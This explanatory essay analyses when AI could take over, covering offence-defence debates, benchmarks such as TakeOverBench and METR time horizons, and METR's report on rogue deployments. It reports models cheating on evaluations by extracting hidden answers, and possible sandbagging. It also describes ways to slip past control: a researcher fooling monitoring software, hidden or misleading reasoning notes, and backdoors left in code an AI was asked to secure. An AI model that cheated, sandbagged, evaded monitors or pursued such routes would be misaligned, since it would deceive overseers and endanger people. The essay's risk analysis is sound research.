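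Slowing AI down gains more time when defences are already improving. If defences raise the takeover level by 5 points a year, halving the frontier's growth from 15 to 7.5 points a year extends the time until AI reaches that level from three years to twelve. If the level stays still, the same slowdown extends the time only from two years to four.

The formula assumes steady growth, which may be badly wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose two AI projects start with 120 and 100 units of power. If both double every year, the first stays 20% ahead. If each project's percentage growth instead rises in proportion to its power, the first reaches 300 by the time the second reaches 200, and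 1,200 by the time the second reaches 400. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that lets one project expand before anyone else can react. A jump of 30 points would take the frontier straight from apparent safety to the takeover level.

### The case that no defence is enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI "a dicey affair". Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to win by means that people could not have foreseen. A general planning a city's defences in 1900 would have considered artillery and blockades but not nuclear weapons, because nobody then knew how to release energy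 from atomic nuclei.

In the route model, this is a claim about routes people don't know about. Suppose people raise the level of every known route to at least 85, but an AI with a capability of 75 could discover and use another. The takeover level is then 75, and more work on the known routes won't raise it.

This argument is much stronger for an AI far beyond human ability than for one near the takeover level. Finding a route that nobody has thought of takes capability, so the unknown routes may require a very capable AI. People can also obstruct a plan without knowing what it is. An unfamiliar weapon still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to build it, so an AI denied all of these might be unable to build a weapon it had designed.

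In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could easily get what it needed by using human computers, factories and DNA synthesis laboratories until it had built something better. They also expect a million copies to be running soon after AI becomes smart enough to take over with that many. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. If they are right, people could not rely on a long period in which AI was smart enough to take over but lacked the copies or equipment to do it.

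*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, replies that intelligence can't always make up for a bad position. A superintelligent chess player with only a king and pawns would lose to an ordinary person with a full set of pieces. This is a good argument for limiting an AI's access, but it doesn't show how weak a real AI's position would be. A company that connects its AI to its servers, bank accounts and laboratories gives it substantial resources. Chess also has fixed rules that both players know, whereas an AI might find strategies that its opponents didn't know were possible.

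Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judges the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven, partly because they do not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. But anyone who claims that defences will hold also has a lot to prove. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* points out that aligned AI would have to be able to defend against every dangerous technology, not just most.

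Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic for a more political reason. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he doubts that people with trustworthy AI would use it as aggressively as defence might require, because of their laws and norms and the difficulty of coordinating. On this view, humanity could lose even if a good defence were technically possible.

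### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin mainly argues against a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

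Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. That doesn't fit the rest of the scenario, in which medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate diagnosis and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, though he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop even measles. Stopping measles would take a reduction near the top of that range, because epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.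 After a tenfold reduction, each case would still cause more than one new case. An AI could also design a disease to get around these measures, although Buterin thinks that sensors able to recognise unfamiliar viruses would make it hard to infect the world silently.

He argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attack if the attack would probably at least partly fail. He does not claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed. By the logic of the attempt threshold, the risk of failure would deter an AI that is doing well more than one that expects to be deleted.

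Buterin's defences depend on three conditions:

1. The leading AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security.
2. It cannot immediately hack and disable everyone else's defences.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences at all.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy their security from the same supplier. On the second, he expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers can use AI that is good at finding bugs to fix their code before releasing it. He tells sceptics that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes. But the copies might be able to write secure code and choose not to.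 A misaligned AI asked to secure a power station, for example, could leave itself a way in.

To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of attempts to manipulate them. A person would then face a superintelligent persuader with help from an AI only slightly less capable. Getting such help to everyone would be difficult, but he thinks protecting just the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions might be enough.

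In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied by challenging Buterin to write an alternative scenario, running to about 2035, in which misaligned AI systems win the trust of political and corporate leaders but still can't take over. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems, such as explaining how the tools meant to resist persuasion got built. The challenge is fair, because people who already trusted a misaligned AI might well ask it to build those tools.

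Critics have also objected that a country able to prevent a sudden massacre could still lose a war. France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an AI that commanded the robot armies of the United States and China. Buterin's first condition answers this objection only if military power is divided among systems that the leading AI does not control. His defences seem most useful for making a quick takeover difficult, and much less useful once one AI runs most of the world's industry and armed forces.

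Buterin says people can raise or lower the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else. He argues that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead, so a country that races to build a single dominant AI may remove the countermeasures it would need if that AI were misaligned. He therefore favours spreading AI capabilities widely, though he also supports slowing the development of superintelligence.

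Spreading AI capabilities could backfire if attackers have the advantage. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the spread of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) would end in disaster even if every system obeyed its owner, because vicious people could order an attack while better people were still hoping for peace. So whether many capable AI systems are safer than one depends heavily on the balance between offence and defence.

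### What history suggests

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that technological revolutions have seldom given attackers or defenders a lasting advantage. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed defences. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though armies replaced swords and horses with tanks and aircraft.

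His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also endangers the people who use it to attack.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. One commenter pointed out that governments keep most of their cyber operations secret, so outsiders can't judge the balance between attack and defence there very well. Another commenter, Ben Stewart, named technologies that shifted the balance for a time, such as cannons, which made castles far less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire, which helped defenders in the First World War. Deaths in war also depend on much besides weapons, including who chooses to fight.

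The researcher Cullen O'Keefe develops this last objection in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024). The balance concerns a particular pair of opponents and usually a particular territory, so worldwide deaths don't measure it. Deaths can rise when defence has the advantage, because wars then last longer. He suggests looking at who controls territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together hold about 30% of the world's land. He is almost certain that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%.

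O'Keefe's most important argument is that a takeover needs only a temporary advantage. Many states have conquered or destroyed others, and it did not help the victims that their conquerors later had to defend themselves. An attacker with a brief advantage may even hurry to use it before it disappears. If L stayed above the frontier for 50 years, a three-month dip below it might still be enough for a takeover.

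He also doubts that an AI would need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it poisoned the atmosphere, people would have to live in sealed buildings, but an AI that no longer needed human labour might hardly be affected. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Wei Dai similarly argues that a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon has nothing to defend. An AI near the takeover level might not be able to ignore the harm to people, because it could still need them to run its power stations and repair its servers.

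O'Keefe adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, which matters more than the average if the main worry is extinction. A reader replied that wars once took place locally and at different times, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, by the reader's figure, but barely affected the worldwide total. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point, and it weakens his evidence for a trend.

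We also can't learn from history what would happen with weapons that nobody wanted to use. The pseudonymous writer gwern gives the example of salted bombs, nuclear weapons built to spread long-lasting radioactivity. He says there is no serious scientific doubt that they are feasible, but a state gains little from poisoning land it hopes to live on. Only a handful of states have ever been able to build them, so we can infer little from their absence about what an opponent with different needs would do.

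*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a better reason to expect some stability, which is that people will pay more to counter a new weapon the more it threatens. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay nearly $10 billion to stop them. By this logic, a threat to humanity's control of its future should attract enormous spending. But defence would still depend on someone recognising the threat in time and on a counter being available at some price.

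History therefore supports little more than a modest expectation that defenders will respond to AI. War on the Rocks, a military affairs outlet, warns that past attempts to forecast changes in the offence-defence balance have often failed. This should make people cautious about confident predictions for either side.

### When both sides get stronger

Buterin argues that both sides would gain AI powers, but this doesn't establish which side would gain more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. In simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

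Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 9 | Almost 100% |
| **50%** | 25 | Almost 100% |
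| **90%** | 9 | Almost 100% |
| **99%** | 1 | 63% |
| **99.9%** | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender. But if an attacker needs only one flaw, its chances of success barely fall until the defender has found nearly all of them. Buterin could therefore be right that computer security will eventually favour defenders, even if the years before that are more dangerous than the present.

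For the moving level, this means g_L might be negative at first and large later. Suppose the level in the opening example falls by 5 points a year before it starts to rise quickly. The frontier would reach it after 18 months, so defences that became excellent in the third year would come too late.

Defence depends on speed as well as strength. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, points out that installing a repair takes longer than attacking, which leaves a period of vulnerability. If an attacker needs 60 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and defenders need 30 days to install the repair, the defenders are safe. But if AI cuts the attacker's time to one day and the defenders' to 15, the systems are exposed for two weeks, even though both sides are faster. This is most likely where people have to approve or carry out the repair, because faster software doesn't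 make those people work faster.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen raises a similar worry about society as a whole. He grants that people have usually dealt with technological dangers as they arose, as when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, and he expects this approach to work well with AI in the short term. Over a longer period, it works only if capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts can miss a sudden change even when it is imminent. Admiral William Leahy, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

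### Advantages on each side

An attacker may need only one weakness to break into a computer, but taking over the world would probably require a long series of actions. An AI that depended on secrecy would have to avoid detection every time. If it had to take 50 actions, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it, it would have a 36% chance of finishing undetected (0.98⁵⁰). This favours defenders, who need to notice only one of the actions, provided people believe the warning and act on it.

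In an interview, Buterin also argued that defenders can survive one domain favouring attackers, because other domains can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but warfare as a whole did not clearly come to favour attackers. Whether this argument applies to a takeover depends on whether winning in one domain would be enough, as the single domain theorem requires.

Defenders must also obey laws that an attacker can ignore, and what the law allows depends on who the defender is. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but generally can't break into somebody else's to disable an AI there. Police have wider powers, but only within their own country. Armies and intelligence services can act abroad, but another government may treat this as an act of war.

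These limits matter most when the AI's owner doesn't want anyone to stop it. A company that finds its own AI misbehaving can switch it off at once, but if the company insists that the AI is safe, or wants it to take over, a defender may have to persuade a court or a foreign government before acting. A legislature could give defensive AI wider powers in advance, but people might reasonably fear a system with permission to break into any computer it classified as dangerous.

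Obeying the law also helps defenders, because they can openly raise money, hire staff, work with power companies and ask the public for help. They can order a data centre to shut down and expect its operators to comply. An AI in hiding has to do everything under a false identity or through people it has deceived, any of whom might expose it. Defenders also start with nearly all of the world's computers, factories and weapons. Much of this advantage disappears if people have already put an AI in charge of those resources.

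### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Many plans for defence rely on good AI to stop bad AI, which leaves open who would stop the good AI if it turned out to be misaligned. That question is hardest to avoid if only a superintelligent AI agent can stop another from having a decisive strategic advantage, a claim Carlsmith calls "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" (SI stands for superintelligent). If so, the first such agent would have that advantage until somebody built a second.

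A simple calculation shows how much a second one would help. Suppose each superintelligence has a chance m of being misaligned. One that faces no rival takes over if it is misaligned, so the risk is m. If there are two, assume that they take over together if both are misaligned. If only one is, it defeats the loyal one with a chance w. When the two are misaligned independently, the risk is

m² + 2m(1 − m)w.

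If a superintelligence has a 30% chance of being misaligned (m), a single one carries a 30% risk of takeover. The effect of adding a second depends on w, the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would beat a loyal one. The risk falls to about 17% if w is 20%, stays at 30% if w is 50%, and rises to about 43% if w is 80%. Under these assumptions, a second superintelligence reduces the risk only if a loyal one would beat a misaligned one more than half the time. If the same training flaw always affected both, the risk would stay at 30% however good the defence was.

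In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith urges people to look for ways the claim might be false and put them into practice. He also suggests that many of the benefits of superintelligence might come from large numbers of fast AI systems only somewhat smarter than humans, which he thinks would probably be notably safer. People could then avoid building agents that only a superintelligence could stop, at least until someone else built them.

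The claim looks weakest where checking is much easier than attacking. For example, an untrusted AI could write a program and a mathematical proof that the program has certain security properties. A small, simple proof checker can verify every step, so people don't have to trust the AI or match its intelligence. But they still have to state the right properties, and Buterin himself says that capturing what people intend is much of the difficulty. No comparable check exists for political advice or a plan to defend a city, so people might have to rely on an AI whose judgement they couldn't fully evaluate.

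Buterin expects an AI assistant to be able to protect its user from a slightly stronger persuader, which would make the claim false for small differences in capability. But if the assistant also had to be superintelligent, people would still be trusting a superintelligence. Dividing that trust among many assistants would help only if they did not all have the same flaw.

### How long a defender's lead lasts

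Defenders often get access to new AI capabilities before most attackers. A company can let governments and security firms use its latest model while keeping the weights private. Attackers may then have to wait for a similarly capable open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run it.

If open-weight models trail the frontier by τ years, they are g_C × τ points behind it. For example, if the frontier gains 15 points a year (g_C = 15), a six-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points. If the takeover level were 30 points above today's frontier and didn't move, the frontier would reach it in two years and open-weight models in two and a half.

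During the lag, defenders can use the frontier model to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. How much the lag helps depends on what needs repairing. Six months is plenty to update a website but may not be enough to replace the control equipment in a country's power stations. A thief who stole the frontier model's weights would end the lag immediately.

Safeguards within an open-weight model are a poor substitute for the lag. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an existing open model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. The developer also can't recall the weights once they are public. This complicates Buterin's proposal to spread AI capabilities widely, because a shorter lag would help weaker defenders catch up but also give them less time to prepare for attackers with the same models.

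The lag helps against people who misuse copied models and against an open-weight model that tries to take over by itself. In both cases, defenders have already had time to work with a model at least as capable. The lag doesn't help against a takeover by the frontier model, because nobody has had a stronger model to prepare with. The defenders' most capable AI is then either the frontier model, which they can't trust, or an older model. If they trust only a model that is six months old, they are 7.5 points behind the frontier model.

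A misaligned frontier model might also act inside its developer's computers before anyone outside knew it existed. Early access to the model would help outside defenders only if the developer granted it before using the model internally. Even then, the defenders would be asking the model to find weaknesses it might later use.

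## Estimating the level from what AI systems can do

The takeover levels in the earlier calculations were invented, because nobody has measured a real one. One way to estimate it starts from the AI and has four steps:

1. Choose a route by which a takeover might succeed.
2. List the capabilities an AI would need for that route.
3. Set a red line for each capability, meaning the lowest score that would be enough.
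4. Test existing models and compare their scores with the red lines.

If a route needs m capabilities, and an AI scores cⱼ on a capability whose red line is rⱼ, the AI can use the route only when

min(c₁ − r₁, c₂ − r₂, …, cₘ − rₘ) ≥ 0.

If a route to takeover has red lines of 80 for hacking and 70 for long-term planning, an AI that scores 95 in hacking and 50 in planning is 20 points short in planning, and getting better at hacking won't help it. Whether an AI can succeed by a given route depends on the capability that is furthest below its red line, while the overall takeover level depends on which route is easiest.

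This rule is a little too strict, since an AI may make up for a weakness with a strength. An AI that is bad at persuasion but good at hacking could steal money and pay people to do the persuading.

### TakeOverBench

In January 2026, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, launched TakeOverBench, a website that carries out most of these steps. Otto (2026) explains in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that the site's list of capabilities comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper that names nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether somebody is testing it. Self-proliferation means escaping, copying itself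 and getting the money and computers to keep running.

The four takeover scenarios on TakeOverBench require between one and seven AI capabilities. Taking over with weapons of mass destruction requires seven, and taking over by persuasion and manipulation requires six. AI systems that already hold powerful positions could take over by colluding if they had only three capabilities: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. For the fourth scenario, in which an AI improves itself beyond human control, TakeOverBench lists only AI development.

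Self-improvement therefore looks like the easiest route, but it is better understood as a way to gain the capabilities that the other routes need. If an AI designed a more capable successor, the successor would still have to keep its computers running and defeat governments by some other means.

For the fourth step, the website relies on tests that other researchers have built. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* listed these best scores in April 2026:

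| Capability | Test | What a model has to do | Best score | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical weapons** | ChemBench | Answer chemistry questions | 66% | 13 |
| **Biological weapons** | Virology Capability Test | Answer questions about laboratory virology | 48% | 4 |
| **Cyber-offence** | CyBench | Solve hacking exercises | 55% | 6 |
| **AI development** | MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 61% | 4 |
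| **Long-horizon planning** | METR's time horizon | Complete long software tasks | 12% | 4 |
| **Political strategy** | ForecastBench | Predict future events | 23% | 7 |
| **Situational awareness** | Situational Awareness Dataset | Answer questions about itself and its circumstances | 85% | 4 |
| **Persuasion** | MakeMeSay | Get a conversation partner to say a secret word | 60% | 13 |
| **Self-proliferation** | RepliBench | Carry out separate parts of self-replication | 68% | 13 |

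The tests leave out deception, which is one of the nine capabilities and matters to almost any takeover. Some of the tests only loosely measure the capability they are paired with. Predicting an election is much easier than winning one, and tricking somebody into saying a word is very different from persuading a general to change sides. Three of the scores were over a year old because nobody had published results for newer models.

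Nobody has managed the third step. A reader asked whether a projected score of 100% meant that TakeOverBench expected a takeover then. Otto replied "Not really" and explained that no one knows at what capability level a takeover could happen. In his launch post, he concedes that researchers have barely studied the takeover scenarios, don't know exactly where the red lines are, and couldn't always measure a red line with existing tests even if they knew where it was. Without known red lines, the scores can show that models are improving but not how far they are from being able to take over.

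### Where the 40-hour figure comes from

The nearest thing to a numerical red line is a figure for METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the procedure. The researchers run a model about eight times on each task, find out how long people need for the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

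P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.8 and gives the model about a 10% chance on a 40-hour task.

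This has the same shape as the curve in the route model, with task length in place of the strength of the defences. Longer tasks are harder, but the measure leaves out how defenders can notice what the model is doing and respond.

TakeOverBench at first set 100% on its planning scale at a horizon of 8 hours. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in a comment on the launch post that METR did not consider 8 hours enough autonomy for a takeover, and called 40 hours "our working lower bound". When another reader asked whether METR had an official view on this, Kwa said his phrase was perhaps too strong and that it might be more accurate to call 40 hours "an initial guess at a warning threshold". He pointed to METR's report on GPT-5 as the source but said he didn't know the exact reasoning.

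He did argue that people can't really start a viable company from a plan that takes only about a week of work. An AI that did something equivalent with a 40-hour horizon, while continuously evading detection, would have to exploit advantages that people lack and overcome many of the weaknesses of current AI systems, such as poor performance against opponents and in groups.

The website's data collector agreed that 8 hours was somewhat arbitrary, and within a week the scale had changed to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the table at 12%, a horizon of a little under five hours, which would have been 60% on the old scale.

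Kwa's threshold was also for something short of a takeover. It was meant to warn of two developments that METR regards as precursors to significant takeover risk. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. If AI can do neither, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it acknowledges that there may be other paths, such as sabotage inside AI companies. But an AI might manage either one and still be far from able to take over.

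When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected that OpenAI's models might reach a horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026 on an aggressive extrapolation, and probably less than 20 hours on most others. It judged that this would be insufficient for either precursor. It reasoned that a tenfold speed-up requires almost complete automation, because if reading and correcting an AI's code takes more than 10% of the time it would have taken to write it, the speed-up can't reach ten, however fast the AI works. Rogue replication would require an AI to manage complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for it. METR also noted that agents able to complete hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

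These are good reasons to think 20 hours was too low, but they would also have supported a threshold of 30 or 100 hours instead of 40.

### How close the models of 2026 are

In June, METR (2026) got three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The first estimate is well below 40 hours and the other two are far above it, but METR did not consider any of them robust.

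Part of the difficulty was a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, so a few successes or failures on those tasks can change the estimate a great deal.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November, after adding much longer tasks. According to The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the best models had reached about 40 hours some ten months after Kwa's comment. The comparison is loose because Kwa was guessing about the horizon on the old set of tasks.

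A reading near 40 hours could be wrong partly because it's uncertain how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a reading of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

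Because horizons are growing so quickly, a large error in the horizon is a fairly small error in time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. But the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours covers nearly ten doublings, or about three years.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Treating each doubling as a fixed number of points towards the takeover level adds an assumption that the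 data don't fully support.

### Checkable tasks and messy work

Unlike taking over the world, METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

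OpenAI's records of its own research support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, not a week. Success also varied greatly with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

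In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data like this to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He is right that an AI's time horizon on tidy tasks shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well it would do a messy job. But the trend in OpenAI's figures isn't reassuring, since success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

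The gap matters more for some routes than others. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack on a program has worked, so hacking resembles the work at which models are improving fastest. A politician courting an ally may not know for months whether it worked. If AI keeps improving faster at work it can check, it may pass the red lines for a cyberattack long before those for political influence, and a general measure of capability would not show the difference.

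### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which comes closer to measuring AI against real defences. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

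METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that in February and March, agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible" within months.

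The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, which are the abilities an AI would need most against people trying to stop it.

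One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. A present-day AI would find it harder than the researcher did to hide a plan, because it has to reason in text to solve hard problems and the company can read that text. This defence would fail if later models could plan an attack without writing it down, or learned to write misleading notes.

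In the terms of the working definition, METR specified the AI's access (what the company already allows its agents to use) and the defences (the company's own). Its conclusion is therefore much more informative than a test score, but it covers only an early step. An AI that kept a rogue deployment running would still have to turn it into lasting control. METR's reassuring conclusion also depends partly on an active investigation, which a company may not start if it suspects nothing.

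*International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar list of missing abilities, according to the summary in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Models would need to be far better at carrying out long plans without help, hiding their actions from their human supervisors, getting into systems outside the laboratory, and keeping people from switching them off.

### Tests without an opponent

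Few tests include anyone who is trying to make the AI fail. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, tracks hacking with tasks at four levels, from those a technical non-expert could do to those that need an expert. The report also tracks self-replication, but with "simplified" tasks. Passing them shows that a model can copy itself from one computer to another under test conditions. Outside the test, the company renting out the computers might notice an unpaid bill, or the police might trace the payments.

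Opposition matters partly because it can stop an attacker from trying again. A plan might have ten steps, each as hard as a week-long task on which the AI has a 50% chance of success. If one failure exposes the plan, the AI's chance of completing all ten steps is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If nobody is watching and the AI can make three independent attempts at each step, its chance of completing a step rises to 87.5%, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. With *q* at 25%, the same AI attempting the same plan would be above the takeover level if nobody was watching and far below it if one failure exposed the plan.

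Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. A model may do better with tools that its testers didn't give it, or when thousands of copies work together. Some tests are also faulty. When METR removed seven problematic tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model might also do badly on purpose. METR found no sign of this, but said its evidence on the question was weak.

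### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, starts from human extinction as an outcome instead of from test scores. It examines three ways AI might contribute to extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately making the climate unliveable). It then works out what an AI would need to succeed.

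They concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human maintenance. In the terms used here, the goal is a propensity, and control of physical systems may come from access that people have granted. The capabilities in the strict sense are deception, independent operation, and whatever technical skill the AI uses to gain control that nobody has given it.

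According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist similarly argues that extinction would be harder to bring about than many people assume.

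Killing everyone would be difficult, since even a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, scattered across the world. But those survivors would have no functioning armies or governments to resist an AI that was still running, so the difficulty of killing everyone is weak evidence about how hard it would be to take over. An AI that seized control by lying to officials might not need to kill anyone, and RAND's scenarios don't cover that route. RAND's study is most useful for its method, which starts from a specific outcome and derives the requirements for it. Those requirements can't be derived from benchmark scores alone.

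### Why company thresholds are not takeover levels

AI companies have set their own capability thresholds, and models have begun to cross them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. That level concerns what a model could do to well-defended computer systems, so reaching it does not by itself make a model takeover-capable. Lasting control of human affairs would take much more, unless winning in cybersecurity alone were enough for a takeover.

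A threshold of this kind also covers only one capability. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which is separate from the one for cybersecurity. There is no rule for combining results from different thresholds into a chance of takeover.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows the difference most clearly. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set it at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. In August 2026, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it gave METR 11 weeks to investigate.

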